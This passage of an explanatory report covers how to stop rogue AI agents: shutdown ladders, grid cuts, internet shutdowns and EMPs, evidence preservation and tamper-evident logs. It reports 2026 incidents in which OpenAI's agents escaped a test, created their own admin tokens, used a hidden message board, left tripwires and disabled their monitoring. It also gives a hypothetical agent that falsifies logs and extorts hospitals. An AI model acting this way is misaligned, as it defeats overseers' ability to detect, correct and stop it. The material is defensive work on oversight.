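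Regulators are working on rules to keep data centers connected to the grid through brief disturbances, and PJM expects NERC's standards to include such requirements in 2027. These rules wouldn't make an emergency power cut more effective, because backup power would still start when the grid supply was cut and stayed off. Savalia reports that NERC issued an alert in May 2026 asking grid planners to collect data centers' UPS settings and details of their protective devices. Access to this information might help responders a little, because they would know what kind of equipment a data center had.

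### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues sort the ways to stop an out-of-control AI into six ranked levels. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or tokens that nobody knows about |
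| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect its network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | There are many firms to reach, one missed path can be enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
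| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside the US |

The first two kinds of failure have already happened in some form. OpenAI's agents used a message board for weeks before the company understood what it was, and the agents also made their own administrator tokens.

Officials would turn to this last resort if the developer refuses to act, if it is unable to act, if the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or if nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause these conditions itself by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false data, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would occur together in one in 10,000 emergencies. But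 Colgan and colleagues expect a hostile system to try to bring about all four at once.

The illustrative case is the mid-sized firm described earlier. Its agent extracts payments from victims including utilities and hospital systems, presents the payments as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders do. It runs on computers in leased space in a colocation data center, a building whose operator rents room to many companies. The first three rungs fail because the agent falsifies its logs, creates its own credentials and runs outside the developer's control. That leaves the building's operator, the network carriers and the electric utility to cut it off.

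Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. Officials might disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency, but they would probably feel bound by normal procedure if an agent were extorting hospitals from a known address. Colgan and colleagues expect a power shutdown to be most wanted in this second kind of case.

The white paper lists five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. If private firms won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route and the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

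Officials would cut grid power as a last resort, when the data center's operator won't cooperate or can't. But the operator also controls the batteries and generators, so an operator who refuses to shut down can leave them on. An operator willing to turn them off could have opened the breakers to the servers instead, without involving the utility. A grid cut therefore helps mainly where the backup equipment fails, the fuel runs out, or police can enter the building and turn off the generators. It might also put pressure on a hesitant operator, since diesel is expensive.

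Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. According to DW, the AI Kill Switch Act would not involve a physical switch.

PJM proposed cutting power to some large data centers, but only during electricity shortages. Federal regulators rejected the plan in October 2026 and left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The plan might have made an emergency stop harder. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that new data centers of 50 megawatts or more could have avoided the cuts by bringing their own generation. That would have given them a reason to install equipment that keeps them running when grid power is cut.

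### Easy for engineers, slow for officials

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from advanced AI, sound much more optimistic about this step. In an appendix on emergency shutdown, they call shutting down AI systems that are still contained in data centers "relatively technically straightforward." They also give data center controls, including switches that turn off chips, their highest rating for technical readiness.

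The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two groups address different questions. Barnett and colleagues describe the engineering and assume that someone with authority over the building wants it off. In that case they are clearly right, since a data center's staff can open its breakers in minutes. Colgan and colleagues ask whether American officials could lawfully get the power cut in time if the staff didn't want to do it, and conclude that they could not. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the obstacle is mainly legal, because the people who wrote the grid's rules never anticipated that an industrial site might need disconnecting so urgently. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself somewhere else.

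Backup power is the main engineering obstacle described in the white paper, but it only hinders people trying to cut the electricity from outside the building. How quickly a physical shutdown can happen therefore depends mostly on whether the operator agrees to it.

Companies may not agree quickly. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two leaders of the same institute, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. It cites cases in which developers saw models plan to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each one. The events of 2026 are more mixed. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 when the government ordered it to restrict access, and OpenAI stopped all training and inference on its research model and related models within a week of learning what its agents had done. But OpenAI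 never meant to release the research model, so stopping it cost little revenue. Neither case shows whether a colocation operator would shut down a building full of paying tenants because of one customer's agent.

Cutting the electricity is also less practical when the target is small. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that control over energy is most useful where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible facilities, such as those for major training runs. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with models in use, which can run on a single server. A utility could stop that server from the substation only by cutting off everything else in the building, so it would make more sense to send a technician to the rack.

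Both papers assume that the system hasn't moved to other computers. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Barnett and colleagues say that a system spread across personal computers would be much harder to shut down, and perhaps technically impossible.

### Options against a system that has spread worldwide

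The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures that a country could in principle take in that case, alone and at short notice: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and releasing specialized AI tools against the rogue system. All three would be damaging and might not work.

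An internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from spreading and coordinating. One method is to interfere with the gateway protocols, the rules that separate networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. *How to kill a rogue AI*, 112.ua's summary of the proposals, explains that a complete disconnection may be practically impossible because there are so many cables and so much spare capacity. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy running, and responders would lose the network they need to find those copies and to talk to one another.

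An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion far above the ground could damage the computers themselves. The pulse induces strong currents in wires and can burn out electronics over a wide area. In 1962, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. Nobody can aim such a pulse at particular computers. It could disable hospitals and water systems while machines in shielded buildings survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

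Specialized AI tools would do less physical damage than the other two options. But they would have to enter the same machines as the rogue system, often without the owners' permission, and defeat it after human defenders had failed. Their makers would also need a reliable way to stop them afterwards.

Barnett and colleagues mention similar last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but only as subjects for research. Some of their other suggestions would take effect earlier, while a system is still trying to spread. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms could check more strictly that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an agent to rent machines or earn money. Security teams could look for and fix software flaws before an agent can use them. Barnett and colleagues also want automatic circuit breakers in stock markets,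 power grids and supply chains, to limit the damage if a system spreads anyway.

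## Preserving tamper-evident records

Cutting a machine's power also erases its memory. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, that memory may hold the only record of a payment it was about to make, or of a token nobody knew it had. Responders could use this information to find pathways they have missed. Later, investigators and courts will want to know what the system did and whether the stop was as complete as the operator says.

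Records that survive the stop may still be false, because an intruder, an AI agent with administrator access or a company trying to avoid embarrassment could have edited them. A tamper-evident log makes later changes and deletions detectable, but it is much less useful for detecting entries that were false or missing from the start.

### What investigators need

An investigator would probably start with the prompts that the wholesaler's program sent to the model and the outputs that came back. Records of tool calls show which of the model's requests the program carried out, and the bank's records show which payments took effect. If several agents worked together, their messages to one another may explain actions that make no sense in a single transcript. Logs of credential use and cloud commands show whether the agent created new access tokens for itself or started other machines.

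Investigators also need the exact model version, its settings and its weights so that they can rerun the situation many times to see how often the model repeats the behavior and whether a proposed fix prevents it. They still need the transcripts, because a rerun may not reproduce what happened. Most services pick each word partly at random, and the agent's behavior also depended on what its tools sent back.

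The shutdown needs its own record of who gave the order, when each command went out, what response it got, and which machines did not respond. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as best current practice, advises responders to note how far each system's clock differs from standard time. Suppose responders stopped the wholesaler's agent at 2:05:00 p.m. and the bank logged a payment at 2:05:30. If the bank's clock was 40 seconds fast, the payment went through at 2:04:50, before the stop. Without that correction, the stop would appear to have failed.

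Brezinski and Killalea also want notes on the people involved, including what they saw and did, because responders may have to testify years later.

### What disappears first

The same guide tells responders to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear first. Its list predates AI agents but fits them fairly well.

| Evidence, most volatile first | What it holds for an AI agent | When it disappears |
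|---|---|---|
| Processor registers and caches | The step a chip is executing | Within a fraction of a second |
| Memory, running programs, network connections | Requests not yet sent, credentials in use, half-finished answers | When the program exits or the power fails |
| Temporary files | Scratch notes and downloaded tools | At a restart, or when someone deletes the program's workspace |
| Disks | The program's own logs, saved messages | When someone overwrites or deletes them |
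| Logs on other machines | Prompts and outputs at the model provider, tool calls, credential use, cloud commands | When the firm holding them deletes old records |
| Physical setup and network layout | Which machine ran which model version, and what it could reach | When staff rebuild or reconfigure the system |
| Archives | Weights, saved checkpoints, backups | Rarely, unless someone deletes them |

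Logs on other machines survive the shutdown, so they are easy to neglect. But many firms automatically delete logs after a set period, such as 30 days, and responders may take longer than that to learn that a firm was involved. Responders should ask each firm to suspend deletion as soon as its name comes up. This takes one message and doesn't delay other work.

Responders shouldn't rely on the programs installed on the machine under investigation. An agent with administrator access could have replaced the command that lists running programs with one that leaves some out. Brezinski and Killalea recommend bringing trusted tools on read-only media. If the machine is virtual, the operator of the physical server can read its memory without running anything on it.

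They also recommend collecting evidence before analyzing it, and analyzing a copy so that the original stays unchanged. Everyone who handles the evidence should sign for it, so that a court can trace it back to the machine.

### Pausing, copying, isolating or killing a machine

One of the guide's rules conflicts with an emergency stop: "Don't shutdown until you've completed evidence collection." The conflict matters more the longer the copying takes. At 2 gigabytes per second, copying the 16 gigabytes of memory in a small rented computer takes 8 seconds. Copying the 1,536 gigabytes in an eight-chip model server, with 192 gigabytes per chip, takes almost 13 minutes. If the wholesaler's agent pays 50 invoices a minute, it could pay about 640 more while responders copy the memory of the server running its model.

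Pausing the virtual machine before shutting it down removes most of the conflict between stopping an AI system quickly and preserving evidence. The software that manages a cloud's virtual machines can stop giving one of them processor time. The program inside then can't act or erase anything, but its memory stays intact for responders to copy.

| Action | Does the machine keep computing? | What happens to its memory | Main drawback |
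|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No | Stays intact while the physical server has power | Anyone who controls the server can resume it |
| Snapshot while running | Yes | Responders get a copy, if the snapshot includes memory | The agent keeps acting, and many cloud snapshots copy only the disk |
| Isolate from the network | Yes | Stays in place but keeps changing | The program may notice and destroy evidence |
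| Kill | No | Lost | Responders can't recover what existed only in memory |

Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine may set off a "deadman switch", a program that wipes the evidence when it detects that the machine is offline. Pausing the machine before disconnecting it keeps programs on it from reacting. A helper program elsewhere could still react if it stopped receiving a regular signal, and OpenAI's agents left tripwires outside their own runs in July. Isolating the machine also stops it from sending its logs somewhere safe, unless responders leave one outgoing connection open for the logs.

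Pausing isn't always possible. The wholesaler may need the cloud company to do it, and many clouds don't offer it for machines with AI chips attached. An outside device might be able to read the chips' memory directly. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia supports this kind of access, but that the company's current protection for confidential data blocks it.

Model servers usually hold less unique evidence than their size suggests. In the trillion-weight example, the weights take up 1,000 of the 1,536 gigabytes, and the developer normally already has a copy of them. That leaves at most 536 gigabytes worth copying, which takes about four and a half minutes. The agent program's memory is far smaller and more likely to contain unknown credentials. If responders have time to copy only one, they should pause and copy the program's machine and kill the model server.

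Copying everything may also be impractical in a large system. Copying 16 gigabytes of memory from each of 10,000 machines to storage that accepts 100 gigabytes per second takes about 27 minutes. Responders could pause all the machines, copy the memory of those that look unusual plus a random hundred, and kill the rest. When they can't pause a machine and the agent on it could do serious harm within minutes, they should kill it and accept losing what was in its memory. Brezinski and Killalea wrote mainly about intrusions that might lead to a prosecution, and they don't insist that administrators follow their guide rigidly.

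Engineers need to make these choices in advance if software will carry out the stop. OpenAI is working toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A faster stop will leave less evidence unless OpenAI's engineers include a step that pauses and copies the right machines.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

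SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any amount of data into a 32-byte fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)*

Here *m_i* is the *i*th entry, *h_i* is its fingerprint, *H* is the hash function, and || means placing one item directly after the other.

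Suppose a toy hash function *H* gives the remainder after dividing by 97, and the chain starts from 00. The wholesaler's agent makes three payments, of $120, $450 and $80.

1. The first entry gives 00120, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. The second gives 23450, which leaves 73.
3. The third gives 73080, which leaves 39.

Now suppose someone changes the second payment from $450 to $950. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 88 for that entry (from 23950), but the log has 73. To hide the edit, the forger would have to replace 73 with 88. The third fingerprint would then be wrong too, because 88080 leaves a remainder of 4, but the forger could also change that one. The log would then be consistent again, ending in 4 instead of 39.

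The chain therefore helps only if someone outside the forger's reach knows that it used to end in 39. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorizes and logs agents' actions from a separate machine, makes the same point about its own chain. Someone with enough access can rewrite the whole table, and this can be detected only by comparing the table with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. The system also numbers its entries, so a check can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

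Nobody should use the toy function for a real log. A forger could change $450 to $547 and the fingerprint would still be 73.

### Finding one entry among a million

To check one old entry against a chain's latest fingerprint, an auditor has to recalculate every fingerprint after it. In a log of a million entries, that means processing half a million on average. The auditor also has to see all of those entries, some of which may contain other customers' data.

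A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. The log's operator hashes every entry, hashes those fingerprints two at a time, and repeats this until a single fingerprint, called the root, covers the whole log. Certificate Transparency uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, work through a tree with seven entries, numbered *d0* to *d6*:

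| Fingerprint | What the operator hashes to make it |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* | The first six entries, one each |
| *j* | The seventh entry, *d6* |
| *g* | *a* with *b* |
| *h* | *c* with *d* |
| *i* | *e* with *f* |
| *k* | *g* with *h* |
| *l* | *i* with *j* |
| Root | *k* with *l* |

To prove that *d3* is in the log without showing the auditor any other entry, the operator supplies the fingerprints *c*, *g* and *l*. The auditor hashes *d3* to get *d*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, combines *g* with *h* to get *k*, and combines *k* with *l*. If the result matches the root the auditor already has, *d3* is in the log.

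Each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A million entries need about 20 levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so a proof takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

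A similar proof shows that entries have only been added to a log. If an investigator recorded the root on Monday, the operator can prove on Friday that all of Monday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs, each of which would pass every check on its own, and showing one to a regulator and the other to a court. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The regulator and the court could detect the deception by comparing the roots they received for the same number of entries.

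### Keys that a machine erases after each entry

A log can also include an authentication code for each entry, computed with a secret key. But the machine has to store the key, and an intruder who takes over the machine can use the key to forge any entry, including old ones.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solve this by making the machine replace its key constantly.

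1. The machine and a trusted computer agree on a first key, *A_0*.
2. For each entry *j*, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key, *A_j*, to compute an authentication code for the new fingerprint.
3. It hashes *A_j* to make the next key, *A_(j+1)*, and erases *A_j* permanently.

An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds only key 501. The intruder can't run the hash backwards to recover earlier keys, and so can't forge valid codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted computer still has *A_0*, from which it can calculate every later key and check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from *A_j*, so that the intruder can't read the old entries either.

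Engineers call this forward security, and it protects only entries written before an intruder takes control of the machine. After that, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine will write whatever the intruder wants. An intruder who gets in before the machine replaces its key can also change the most recent entry.

The design includes a closing entry, after which the machine erases its last key. An intruder who cuts a log short at entry 300 can't add a valid closing entry there without the right key. A log that stops at entry 300 without a closing entry could be the result of tampering, but a crash or a sudden power cut would look the same. Responders should therefore have every machine close its log during a shutdown when there is time.

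### Outside timestamps and write-once storage

A forger who controls the log and its operator's clocks can backdate a record. An outside timestamping service prevents this. The operator sends the service a fingerprint of the record, and the service returns it with the current time and its own digital signature. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this kind of outside evidence for AI agents and describes it as proof that a record existed at a given time and hasn't changed since. The service never receives the record itself, and its signature doesn't show that the record is true.

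A forger can remove log entries undetected if they were added after the operator last sent out a fingerprint of the log. If a log gains 10 entries a second and the operator sends a fingerprint every minute, up to 600 of the latest entries are unprotected. Sending one every 10 seconds reduces that to 100. Investigators are likely to be most interested in the last few minutes before a shutdown, so responders should send a final fingerprint as part of the shutdown.

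Frequent timestamps don't have to slow the agent down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) groups entries into Merkle trees and sends out only the roots, working in the background. Its design goal is to add less than a millisecond to each event.

None of these methods can prevent deletion. If someone erases the log, the fingerprints kept elsewhere show that it existed but can't restore it. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires storage that can't be erased once written, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Cloud providers now offer a setting that locks a file for a fixed period. In its strictest mode, not even an administrator can delete the file early, even if it was saved by mistake.

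If a reliable connection to a trusted computer is always available, Schneier and Kelsey would skip much of the cryptography and send every log entry there as soon as the machine creates it. Most data centers have such connections, so sending entries away immediately is probably the best way to protect most agents' logs. Erasing the keys is useful for entries that haven't left the machine when the connection fails, possibly because responders cut it.

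### What the log never recorded

All these methods protect entries once they are written. An agent program that pays $9,000 and logs $90 produces a valid chain, and so does a program that logs nothing. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that it does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reports a test of this weakness by Dai and colleagues. They made 28 changes to the log that an agent's own software keeps about itself, omitting real events or inserting false ones. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the changes, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect from the method.

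Zhao also proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends three emails, all with a person's approval, and logs them. In the second, it also sends a fourth email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so someone reading only the log can't tell whether a person approved every email, no matter how many signatures and fingerprints the log carries.

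The table compares three levels of protection against five ways a log can be wrong.

| What goes wrong | Hash chain alone | Fingerprints also held outside | Another party also keeps its own log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits an old entry and recalculates the rest of the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone removes everything since the last outside fingerprint | Missed | Missed | Detected, for events the other party saw |
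| The program never records an event | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the other party saw it |
| The program records something that didn't happen | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the other party would have seen it |

The same reasoning applies to a claim that a shutdown worked. Suppose the wholesaler says its agent made no payments after 2:05 p.m. A single later payment in the bank's log would disprove this if the agent made it. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need complete records from every service the agent could have used to make a payment.

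When records are missing, it is often impossible to tell whether an action was approved. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, a company loses an hour of records while moving them to new storage, and an email from that hour has no surviving approval. Zhao would call the case undecidable, because the approval may have existed, and would report the lost log as a separate failure. That rule is fair for deciding whether to punish a company, but during an emergency it is safer to treat an unexplained gap as a sign that something may still be running.

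### Where the recorder has to sit

An agent that can write to its log can falsify it, so the recorder has to run somewhere the agent can't modify. When OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster in July, they could potentially have altered any log that an administrator of that cluster could edit. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

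Several places are suitable, and each gives a partial view.

- The model server handles every prompt and output, but it can't show whether the program acted on an output.
- A gateway between the program and its tools can record every call that passes through it, including amounts and recipients. It misses calls that take another route.
- The service at the far end, such as the bank, records what took effect but not why.
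- A separate processor beside the AI chips can record their activity. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging one into a spare slot or replacing the server's management controller. A skilled attacker might still be able to feed it false readings.

The wholesaler could combine the first three by matching the provider's, the gateway's and the bank's records against one another, which requires a common reference number on each request. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway's records show four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. Because people also used the account, no one can tell from the records who sent the fourth.

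The recorder's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the people who run the agent should not administer it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that a company that runs both the agent and the log can detect some tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the company. They can avoid this only if someone else holds the fingerprints or keeps a second log.

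Operators also have to decide what happens when the recorder fails. A gateway can refuse every action it can't record, which keeps the log complete but halts the agent during an outage. Or it can let actions through, but then an agent that overloads the recorder can act without leaving a record. For payments and new credentials, refusing seems the better choice.

### Duties to keep records, and what keeping them costs

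Few laws specify what an operator must save when it stops an AI system. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found none with a complete account of what must be preserved. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao objects that this requirement doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them.

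The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary could also subpoena documents and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated an order.

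The bill doesn't define telemetry or say how long a company must keep it. The duty to preserve records begins only with an order, by which time the most volatile evidence may be gone. The bill doesn't mention machine memory or require a company to copy anything before shutting down. The duty also applies only to the company under the order, so the wholesaler and its bank could delete their logs on the usual schedule. The bill might not have covered the July incident, because it excludes what happens in structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped.

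Storage is affordable for most of this evidence. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the trillion-weight model costs $20 a month to keep, and the memory of 10,000 machines with 16 gigabytes each costs $3,200. Transcripts can cost more, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request. At 50 requests a minute and 80 kilobytes each, one agent produces almost 6 gigabytes a day. Keeping the last 30 days for 10,000 such agents costs about $35,000 a month, though storing repeated text only once would cut this considerably. The fingerprints for one agent's requests take up just 2.3 megabytes a day, so they can be kept at little cost.

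Privacy is a harder problem because the wholesaler's transcripts contain suppliers' bank details, and a model server's memory may hold the conversations of customers unconnected to the incident. Brezinski and Killalea tell responders not to collect personal files without a strong reason, and to keep what they collect from people who wouldn't normally see it. Zhao suggests limiting an independent log to the fields an auditor needs to check the claim. That works for routine monitoring, but nobody knows in advance which fields will matter after an emergency.

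As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* keeps the sensitive content encrypted and wipes it when the retention period ends, but leaves the fingerprints and the outcome of each decision. Auditors can still verify the chain afterwards because it covers fingerprints of the content, not the encrypted copy. If the content is short and predictable, such as a phone number, someone could recover it by hashing every possibility and seeing which one matches. Scheduled wiping also has to stop when an investigation begins, or the system will destroy evidence.

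### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

Preserved records help only the people who can see them. After the July incident, several groups asked OpenAI for its logs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted the company to release complete traces of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). In early August, fifteen state attorneys general put OpenAI on formal notice to preserve every record of the incident, including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The notice told OpenAI to keep the records, which is different from handing them over.

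On August 10, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent security lapses, including logs. OpenAI answered Casar and Representative Doris Matsui but did not provide the logs. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes Casar's September 2 reply: "You have failed to release the logs like the letter asked." Casar made the same complaint to Anthropic, which had also not said how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers. He gave both companies until September 15 to respond.

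OpenAI had given Wijk and colleagues access to the agents' transcripts for their August investigation, so outsiders had checked the company's account against the records. But OpenAI chose those outsiders and set the terms of their work.

It is reasonable not to publish such logs in full, because the agents used real attack techniques and stolen credentials, and their transcripts may contain other people's data. These are weaker reasons to refuse a confidential review by lawmakers, who could have looked at selected or redacted logs. Fingerprints stored outside the company in July would have let OpenAI show that whatever it released was unaltered, and let regulators check any later release against the same root.

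Officials have since used stronger tools. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due October 1. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigative subpoena, which Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. OpenAI could decline the lawmakers' request and face only criticism, but to resist a subpoena it would have to be ready to defend its refusal in court.

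The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't necessarily have given Casar the logs. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security obtain records but exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. Congress would receive a report on the incident and the actions ordered, but the report wouldn't have to include the underlying logs. Perez proposes a broader right that would let supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforce access to the evidence on which a stop depends.

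## Who gives the order, and how long it takes

Most of the delays described so far begin when someone gives an order. In the earlier example, stopping 10,000 machines took 20 minutes, and the last token expired after an hour. Before that, someone has to notice the problem, check that it is real and decide to act. After the first warning, this took about a day in one of the two main cases of 2026 and more than a week in the other.

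### Where the time goes

The time from the start of a dangerous activity to a confirmed stop has six parts:

*total = detect + verify + decide + transmit + execute + confirm*

Someone detects a sign of trouble, confirms it isn't a false alarm and decides what to stop. The order then has to reach everyone who controls a pathway, they have to carry it out, and someone has to check the result. Published accounts rarely separate all six steps, so the table combines some of them.

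| Step | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | OpenAI's new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Almost 8 days, from the first command on a Hugging Face server to the alert at OpenAI | 2 days, from the release to Amazon's warning | Alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem |
| Verify and decide | About 5.5 hours, from the alert to the first stopped runs | About a day, from the warning to the government's letter | At most 30 minutes |
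| Transmit and execute | About 10 days, until OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint it found | About 4.5 hours | No published figure |
| Confirm | Staff reported a complete stop 6 days too early | No published figure | No published figure |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main part of the July attack to July 8, which would raise the detection time to 11 days. With either figure, detecting the agents and finding all the copies took up nearly all the time. The five and a half hours from the alert until the first runs were stopped made up only about 1% of the total.

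OpenAI's staff had already made a more damaging decision. On June 27 they let the evaluation continue, although responders had found agents using a message board to move through the network, according to Axios. The alert that finally led to a stop came 22 days later.

Hugging Face, acting on its own machines, ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

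Sending stop commands faster would have saved little time in either the June or the July case. Better monitoring and a better list of pathways would have saved days in July. A different decision on June 27 would also have saved days.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI set a limit on how long its staff can deliberate. Its procedure, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes, has four steps:

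1. Software monitors what a model does and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works.
2. When the software detects something concerning, it alerts the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes.
3. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false.
4. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

OpenAI applies the deadline to its most severe alerts and counts the 30 minutes from when it pages the responders. The rule reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, so the on-call staff would now need a reason to let the evaluation continue. They could still make the same mistake as in June by judging real misbehavior harmless and calling the alert false.

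An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours after their first command on a Hugging Face server to gain administrative access to several clusters. It would be too slow for an agent that already had access to a model's weights, because it could copy them out over a fast connection in minutes.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all inference with tools. No such monitor was running during the July evaluations. The monitors work best if a model's written reasoning matches its actual aims, but Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that it doesn't always. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to reduce the risk of a mismatch.

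OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is working toward autonomous shutdown, which would stop a run without waiting for a person to decide, but The Next Web points out that people still make that decision.

### Weighing false alarms against delay

An automatic stop removes the 30 minutes of checking, but it also acts on every false alarm. How much that matters depends on how rare real emergencies are and how much computing each alarm would shut down.

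Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches half of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. Each day it raises 5 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 200 is real. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, the company needs about 500 hours of work a day, which requires 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

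The 50% catch rate is higher than a real test found. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten trials. It missed half of the 40 in every trial, and rules for responding to alerts can't help with attacks that don't trigger one.

The company could instead pause each flagged task at once and check it afterwards. If tasks last an hour on average, pausing 1,000 harmless ones for 30 minutes each would lose 500 of the day's million hours of work, or 0.05%. If a dangerous agent were paying 50 invoices a minute, stopping it 30 minutes sooner would prevent 1,500 payments. For single tasks, pausing first is clearly better, provided the agent can resume safely.

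It would be a bad rule for an entire model. A stop is worthwhile when

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

where *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* is the harm an immediate stop would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping needlessly. With one real alert for every 200 false ones, the harm has to be more than 200 times the cost. That is easy to satisfy if the cost is half an hour of one agent's time, and much harder if hundreds of millions of people use the model.

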